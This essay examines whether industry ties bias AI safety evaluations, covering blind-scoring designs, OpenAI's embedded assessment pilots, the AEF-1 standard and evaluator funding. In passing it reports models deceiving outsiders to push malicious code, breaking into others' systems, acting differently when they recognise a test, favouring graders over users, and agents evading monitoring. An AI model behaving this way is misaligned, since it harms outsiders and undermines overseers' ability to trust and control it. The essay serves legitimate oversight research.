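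The remaining disagreement between the two organisations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), is over whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. AISI says it cannot tell. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Anthropic sells the newer models and would benefit if customers believed that training had fixed the problem. But it also knows more about that training than AISI does, so its opinion could reflect better information as well as self-interest.

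The comparison is encouraging but limited. AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so each knew at least something about what the other would say. AISI was also arranging for METR to review the transcripts independently, which would have made an overly lenient assessment easier to expose. The case was clear-cut, since almost anyone would call it a failure when a model invents people to push malicious code on a stranger. Affiliation is more likely to affect judgments of borderline cases, such as a model that investigates an outsider's project and then stops. Finally, AISI is a government institute, not an academic team.

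### When labs test each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. Felstead (2025) cites it in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* as an example of cooperation between labs, and argues that joint testing can avoid "blind spots unique to individual labs". Because both sides work for labs, such an exercise cannot show how academics would score the same answers, but it can help show whether labs' tests favour their own models.

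A lab that finds more failures in a competitor's model than in its own may have built a safer model or a friendlier test. If two labs, A and B, each test both models, the results can partly separate these explanations:

home advantage = ½ × [(A's test of B's model − A's test of A's model) + (B's test of A's model − B's test of B's model)]

Suppose A's test finds failures in 10% of answers from A's model and 18% of answers from B's. B's test finds failures in 20% of answers from B's model and 24% of answers from A's. The home advantage is the average of the two gaps, ½ × (8 + 4), or 6 percentage points. Averaging cancels out both the greater strictness of B's test and any general difference in safety between the models.

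A positive result could occur even if the labs had scored themselves fairly. A lab that discovers a failure with its own test will usually try to fix it before release, so its model should do better on that test than on an unfamiliar one. The same would be true of a university that built both a test and a model. Each lab would also have to score the other's transcripts to show how much of the 6 points came from scoring.

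Labs also need to agree on how to treat refusals. On 100 difficult factual questions, one model might get 60 right and 30 wrong and decline to answer ten, while a more cautious model gets 34 right and six wrong and declines 60. The cautious model fails less often if only wrong answers count as failures (6% against 30%), but more often if refusals count too (66% against 40%).

One compromise is to subtract a penalty for wrong answers:

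score = right answers − penalty × wrong answers

The models tie at a penalty of about 1.08, where 60 − 30 × penalty equals 34 − 6 × penalty. The cautious model is therefore preferable only to people who think a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a right answer does good. A lab that has trained its model to admit uncertainty probably did so because it thinks a wrong answer does a lot of harm, and its researchers may well choose a higher penalty for the same reason. Their test would then favour their own model even if they never thought about the ranking.

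### How a lab's outlook can enter a mixed team

The same thing can happen when lab employees and academics write a paper together. Each decision may look like a technical detail, and the academics may agree to it for good reasons.

A team usually chooses which threat to study before it decides what counts as a failure. For example, a professor and a lab engineer might be planning a study of a chatbot's medical advice. The engineer suggests overdoses because the company already has good data on them. The professor is more interested in people who delay treatment because they cannot afford it, but the team chooses overdoses because the data make them much easier to study. The chatbot handles overdoses well, and the paper reports a low failure rate. The problem that worried the professor is missing from the results, even though nobody loosened the criteria for failure.

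A company's outlook can also affect what counts as a useful result in a paper. Berrayana and colleagues argue that a model's rank among its competitors matters more than its absolute score, because businesses typically choose from a catalogue of approved models. This makes sense for a business that has to pick one, but some model will always rank first, even if all of them are too biased to use. A regulator or a person refused a loan might care more about the absolute score. There is no sign that IBM's researchers wanted to hide anything, as they were answering the question their company's customers ask.

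Affiliation can also change what counts as a failure through the choice of grading model. Human scoring is slow, so many teams have a language model score the answers, and an industry lab can offer its own for free. The lab trained that model according to its own ideas about acceptable answers. If the lab thinks a warning makes a risky answer acceptable, its model may pass answers that an academic would fail. A team could check for this by having people score a sample, though the effect would be harder to notice if those people were lab employees.

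But a grader does not always favour its own developer. In the sports example, a Llama judge failed a Llama model's answer and passed one from Google's Flan-T5. This dependence also occurs in teams without a lab author. AISI used Claude Opus 5 to run its simulated scenarios while also testing Opus 5, which tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs. The result may still be right, but repeating the scenarios with another developer's model running them would show whether the choice of model mattered.

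Researchers usually set the threshold for failure last, often after seeing some results. A lab employee who has read thousands of the model's answers may regard a mildly bad one as normal and call only worse ones failures, while an academic seeing such answers for the first time may find them shocking. Either could be right, because familiarity helps people recognise harmless oddities but can also lead them to accept problems they ought to fix. People can disagree in much the same way about a company's formal thresholds, such as the early warning line that METR and Anthropic judged differently.

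The threshold for counting something as a failure matters even when a lab searches its own records thoroughly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after discovering that Claude had broken into outsiders' systems during tests. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the initial scan. Anthropic reported four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording leaves open how many milder cases there were, and an outside team might have set a lower threshold.

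An academic might also persuade a lab to count failures it had been ignoring, or bring a preference for dramatic findings that journals will want. A lab employee may be stricter than an outsider, because they know how a small fault in a test can become a large one in a product that millions of people use. A mixed team's criterion could end up stricter than either side would have chosen alone.

### Scoring the same transcripts blind

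A direct test would have academics, lab employees and mixed panels score the same transcripts without knowing which company made the model. With the model, the threat and the evidence held constant, the scorers' backgrounds would be the main remaining difference.

The transcripts should come from several developers and concern a single threat. Many should be borderline, since everybody would probably agree about the clear failures. The organisers would remove the names of models and companies. They would recruit lab employees from more than one company, because staff at one lab might share habits unrelated to working in industry.

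Everyone would first score the transcripts alone, and then the mixed panels would discuss them and agree on joint scores. Suppose the academics recorded failures in 30% of transcripts when working alone and the lab employees in 20%. A joint rate of 25% would be an even compromise. A rate of 21% would suggest that the lab employees usually persuaded the academics, and 33% would mean that discussion had made people stricter.

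The panels should score the transcripts twice, once with a rule they wrote themselves and once with a rule written by another panel. If academics and lab employees wrote different rules but applied the same rule in the same way, affiliation would matter mainly when a team designs its study. If they disagreed even when using the same rule, better written criteria would not be enough to resolve the disagreement.

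The organisers could also tell a random group of scorers which company made each model. If lab employees became more lenient only when they knew a model was their employer's, loyalty or fear of the consequences would be a likely explanation. If their scores stayed the same, any difference from the academics' scores would more probably come from training and experience.

Such a study need not be very large. Suppose that on 10% of transcripts only the academics recorded a failure, and on 5% only the lab employees did. About 470 transcripts would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the two sides' scores were otherwise stable. The number of scorers matters at least as much as the number of transcripts. With three academics and three lab employees, one unusually strict scorer could create an apparent effect of affiliation.

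Even experts with similar jobs disagree a lot about what counts as a failure. An academic who builds mental health benchmarks told Li and colleagues that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, despite training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of scoring. Another developer, in industry, considered some disagreement legitimate because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. A difference between academics and lab employees would therefore be weak evidence that affiliation matters unless it was larger than the usual difference between two groups of academics.

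Common practice in benchmark design can hide these disagreements. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, which found that the developers of 94% of them disclosed uncertainty about how to label some items. They often responded by excluding borderline cases on which the scorers disagreed too much. This makes a benchmark more consistent but removes the cases where an effect of affiliation would be easiest to see, so a blind study would need to keep them.

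Keeping the scorers blind to the developer would be difficult, because models sometimes mention their own names and people who work with a model every day may recognise its style. The organisers could ask the scorers to guess the developer at the end, then check whether those who guessed correctly had scored differently. Rewriting the transcripts to disguise the style would be riskier, because the wording may be part of what makes an answer harmful.

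Blind scoring would also remove some of the pressure that critics worry about. A lab employee might fear giving a harsh verdict in a paper about the employer's next product, but has little reason to when scoring anonymous transcripts for a stranger's study. So even if blind scores did not differ by affiliation, affiliation could still matter in real papers. To help check this, the organisers could use transcripts from published evaluations and compare the blind scores with those the original teams published.

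## Whether contracts and disclosure can protect independence

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside evaluators offer a test of whether written terms can limit a lab's influence. Enough of the terms are public to compare them with what OpenAI had promised and what evaluators had asked for. None of the four is a university, so the lessons need some adjustment before they apply to mixed teams.

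### The four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced the programme on 16 November. The evaluators are Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The table combines OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, with the evaluators' own announcements.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it will publish |
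|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to help monitor and debug training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
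| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation | One report, with results on released models only |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, 2026) gives the fullest public account of any of the agreements.

### Who picks the question

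An evaluator with full control over its report can still miss the main danger if the lab decides what the evaluator may examine. OpenAI has described its earlier outside testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods. The pilots are deeper but more tightly defined.

OpenAI and METR agreed on one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. The run is OpenAI's largest to date. Choosing by size is reassuring because it leaves OpenAI less room to offer a run that it expects to look good.

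Apollo Research prefers a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo will test four such claims: that training did not reward subversion (a model undermining its developers' control), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Secrecy need not help the developer under this design, since Apollo can report a claim as unverified if it could not see enough to check it. But a danger that no claim covers may go untested.

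Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). A reader would need the exact wording of the agreement to decide who is right. The assessment has two stages, so the scope may still widen. But if Meinke is right, Apollo cannot settle the claim about internal use, because training records do not show what a model did afterwards.

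Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This publication term is one of the most useful in any of the pilots because it lets readers see a refusal and judge whether the missing material mattered, though it does not force OpenAI to show anything.

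### Who approves the staff and who pays

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check people before giving them access to unreleased models. But it could use the same power to keep out a capable critic, and a vague security concern would be hard to challenge. Transluce's promise to report refusals covers requests for access and does not mention rejected staff. Including the number of staff rejected and the general reason for each would be a small burden on OpenAI.

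Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Working unpaid removes one motive to please the company, but someone still has to pay the evaluator's staff, so readers also need to know who funds the evaluator.

The arrangement with Goodfire looks more commercial. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to help OpenAI improve its models, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the labs. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should probably treat it more as technical help than as an independent assessment.

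### Who may redact and who may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is very broad, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process.

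Apollo's terms are tighter in that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Readers may therefore see the conclusions without the evidence for them, much as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* followed a similar process. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

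The more important restriction on Transluce is that it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on an internal one, its public report could give only the first result. The full version would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety work on behalf of the board of its nonprofit foundation. This is valuable because the people responsible for the company would still learn about the problem.

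Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents a mistaken remark from becoming a public finding, but a request for confirmation could reveal who made the remark, particularly if only a few employees had spoken to Apollo.

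Labs also want time to fix problems before the public hears about them. In September OpenAI listed this among seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Whether a delay is reasonable depends on the problem. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as reproducible flaws that attackers could soon use to cause harm and that have a feasible technical fix. A trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards would normally qualify. The policy puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. If a chatbot tends to encourage delusions, for example, there may be no quick fix, and a long delay would mainly keep users uninformed.

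### Who settles disputes, and what happens next time

Disagreements between Transluce and OpenAI about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, which partly meets the Forum's demand for unfiltered communication with boards. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of OpenAI's governance. An arbitrator chosen by both sides would be more convincing, though a company may be unwilling to let an outsider decide which of its secrets to publish.

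Future access is the hardest issue for a contract to address. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with "broader and deeper" access, but have not agreed on the details. Transluce will therefore probably write its first report while it still hopes to improve the terms of the second assessment. This gives it an incentive to soften its findings, though nothing suggests that it will. OpenAI could weaken that incentive by committing now to the second assessment, whatever the first one finds.

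There is some evidence that criticism need not end an evaluator's relationship with a lab. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), published on 22 October, described several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. It also disclosed that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when testing began. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR, and the two have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring. Anthropic also invited METR back after criticism. But METR is prominent, and a lab might find it much easier to drop a little-known professor.

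### How the access compares with Altman's promise

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. EconoTimes reported that Apollo had also said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who are important because "they tell you what you're missing". None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

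"Employee-like" access could reasonably mean less than access to everything, since an ordinary employee may not see every team's secrets. But even a junior employee can usually message a colleague without asking permission, so the outsiders clearly have less freedom to contact staff than the promise implied.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. The industry has not agreed on a standard, but the Forum's letter had proposed minimum conditions two months before the pilots, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

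Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as useful, voluntary work with credible partners, but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right, because the pilots offer far more than a test of a finished model through an API but considerably less than Altman promised. OpenAI says the pilots meet a different set of commitments, under an agreement called the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

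### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Among other things, it requires that the tested company have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and have a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. A checklist turns the conditions into specific questions. Transluce plans to use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI.

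People involved in the project responded to Bak-Coleman's first article on the Forum's members by pointing to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the standard full of loopholes. Bak-Coleman illustrates them with an imaginary evaluator, Andy, who co-founded an AI company, gave his shares to his sister and started an evaluation group with money from one of the company's investors. While Andy is evaluating the company, it offers him a well-paid job. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

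The clearest loophole is in the checklist's employment question, which covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the tested company or a direct competitor. Someone who resigned last month, or who has an offer from the company, can truthfully answer no. Disclosure at *PNAS*, by comparison, covers the previous four years.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One member of METR's team was in talks about a job at Anthropic during its assessment of the company, and METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
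- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show his recent job.

These examples show that the question is badly worded, but not all of them show that readers were misled. METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere in the same report. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover recent jobs and offers even though the specific question does not. But under a general requirement, each evaluator decides what is relevant. A question about the past four years would leave less to judgement.

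Cunningham's case also shows that a tie to a company does not reveal which way someone is biased. He warned about OpenAI's economic research when he left. A reader who knew only that he used to work there might expect him to be lenient, but he could as easily be unusually critical.

Another objection is that AEF-1 forbids control by the company being tested but does not expressly forbid control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter when they write medical guidelines. They let panellists with ties to the maker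 of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also objects that a donor can hold an undisclosed stake in an AI company. This is a serious gap, because a person with shares in a lab could fund an evaluator through a charity, and a reader would see only the charity's name. Evaluators could ask donors who provide more than, say, 5% of their income whether they have a significant stake in a lab. This would be more practical than asking every donor for a full list of investments, which would be intrusive and might drive some away.

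Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 cannot solve the problem of evaluators hoping for future access. Nearly every evaluator wants to return, so disclosures of this hope would be much the same in every report and would not help readers tell a cautious evaluator from a bold one. Even with the protections against retaliation that the Forum's letter asks for, a lab could punish an evaluator by choosing someone else next time, and the reason would be hard to prove.

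Bak-Coleman's complaint about AEF-1's length is less persuasive. The policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about a page, but it deals with conflicts of interest, while AEF-1 also covers other matters, such as the reporting of vulnerabilities. A stronger criticism is that AEF-1 cites almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest outside AI and requires less disclosure of past employment than medical journals do. Its supporters accept that it is unfinished. In its letter, the Forum calls AEF-1 an early example and says "far more work will be necessary". Better wording alone would not be enough, because undeclared ties were common in social media research even in journals with clear disclosure periods.

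### What Transluce's funding figures show

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses its funding in unusual detail. In 2025, 6% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers. Transluce also refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control, and bars staff from evaluating a company in which they or a spouse or dependant have a significant financial interest.

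Donations from OpenAI's employees made up 6% of Transluce's income, so losing them all would have been unwelcome but probably survivable. Anthropic's employees gave more than five times as much, and many of them may own shares in OpenAI's main competitor. If the donations had any effect, a reader of Transluce's report on OpenAI might worry more about harshness than leniency. For a report on Anthropic, the greater worry would be leniency.

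The disclosed percentages do not show how many people gave the money. If Transluce's revenue had been $10 million, Anthropic's employees would have given $3.2 million of it. If 64 people had given $50,000 each, no single donor could do much harm by leaving, but one person who had given the whole sum could remove almost a third of the budget.

Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they donated. That would exclude somebody who left a lab in May, kept their shares and donated in June, as well as a charity whose founder became rich by investing in a lab. The two figures add up to 38%, but the share of revenue from people with a financial interest in the labs could be higher. Both figures are for 2025, while the OpenAI pilot began at the end of 2026.

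None of this shows that the money changed a result. To show that, somebody would have to compare Transluce's findings with those of evaluators who tested the same models but had different donors. Readers can tell from the disclosure which comparison to make. Most evaluators could improve on it by adding the share of their funding that came from their largest donor and an estimate of how much reached them through charities with large stakes in AI companies.

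### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on people inside the lab to explain the records, and the agreements do little to protect those people. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. NPR reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

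The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. The three also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

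Both accounts could be partly true. A person whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still share something the company had not authorised, and a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. The public evidence does not show which happened here.

Whether or not the three broke a rule, other employees may become more cautious and say less to evaluators. If the three did break a rule, even experienced staff who work with evaluators can misjudge what they are allowed to say. If they did not, what is allowed may change after a conversation has taken place. This caution matters most for the informal remarks that help an evaluator decide where to look, which Apollo also cannot publish without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence.

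OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. Staff have also had access to an anonymous hotline since April 2024. But the right to report to government agencies does not cover conversations with METR or Apollo, which are not government agencies. An agreement between a lab and an evaluator could fill this gap by naming the employees who may talk to the evaluator and the subjects they may discuss. It could also promise that nobody will lose their job for a good-faith answer within those limits. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should settle any dispute about whether an answer exceeded those limits.

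An AI lab employee who refuses to sign a misleading draft may be risking their job, while a tenured professor on the same paper can refuse and keep theirs. A statement that all authors approved the final text therefore means less when some of them work for the company whose model they tested.

### What carries over to university co-authorship

Contract terms that set the research question and protect the right to publish transfer best to safety evaluation. A mixed team can agree in writing on which threat and models to test, and what counts as failure, before anyone sees results. The agreement can also allow the academics to publish without the lab's consent, as long as they protect genuine secrets, and to continue if the lab authors withdraw. The academics in the US 2020 election study had some of these rights, so such rights are compatible with working on a company's own systems.

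Redaction is harder to control in a joint paper. When OpenAI asks Transluce to remove a passage, Transluce knows about the removal and can tell its readers. A lab co-author can suggest a milder sentence in the first draft, and it will look like ordinary editing. The team could keep a record of every finding removed at the lab's request and publish a summary, as Transluce plans to do with refused access. But the record would not include ideas that the lab author discouraged before anybody wrote them down.

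A lab's support for academics is less visible than a salary, so a paper should list any model credits, fellowships or grants from the lab, even if the lab did not pay for that study. Journals can enforce such rules more easily than the Forum because they can refuse to publish.

Cooling-off periods would work badly at universities. Many doctoral students in AI hope to work for an industry lab, and a university could hardly forbid them to do so for a year after each joint paper. It would be more realistic to have authors disclose any current talks with the lab about a job, and to give the final decision on the failure criterion to someone who is not looking for a job there.

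Joint work can still produce unwelcome findings. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI for some time before the pilot, and their joint research showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions. Readers of Apollo's new reports should know about this collaboration, because past work together can give an evaluator a reason to protect the relationship as well as the knowledge to find problems.

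### What to look for in a mixed team's paper

Few papers will answer all of these questions, and a missing answer is not evidence of misconduct.

1. Who chose the threat, the models and the failure criterion, and did they do so before seeing the results?
2. What data or access did the team ask for and not get?
3. Could the academic authors have published without the lab's permission?
4. Did the lab remove anything, and would it have changed the conclusions?
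5. Has any author recently worked for the lab or a competitor, taken money from one, or discussed a job there?
6. Who paid for the work, including model credits and money that came through charities?
7. Do the authors plan to work with the lab again, and has it already agreed to the terms?
8. Can somebody with no ties to the lab repeat at least part of the study?
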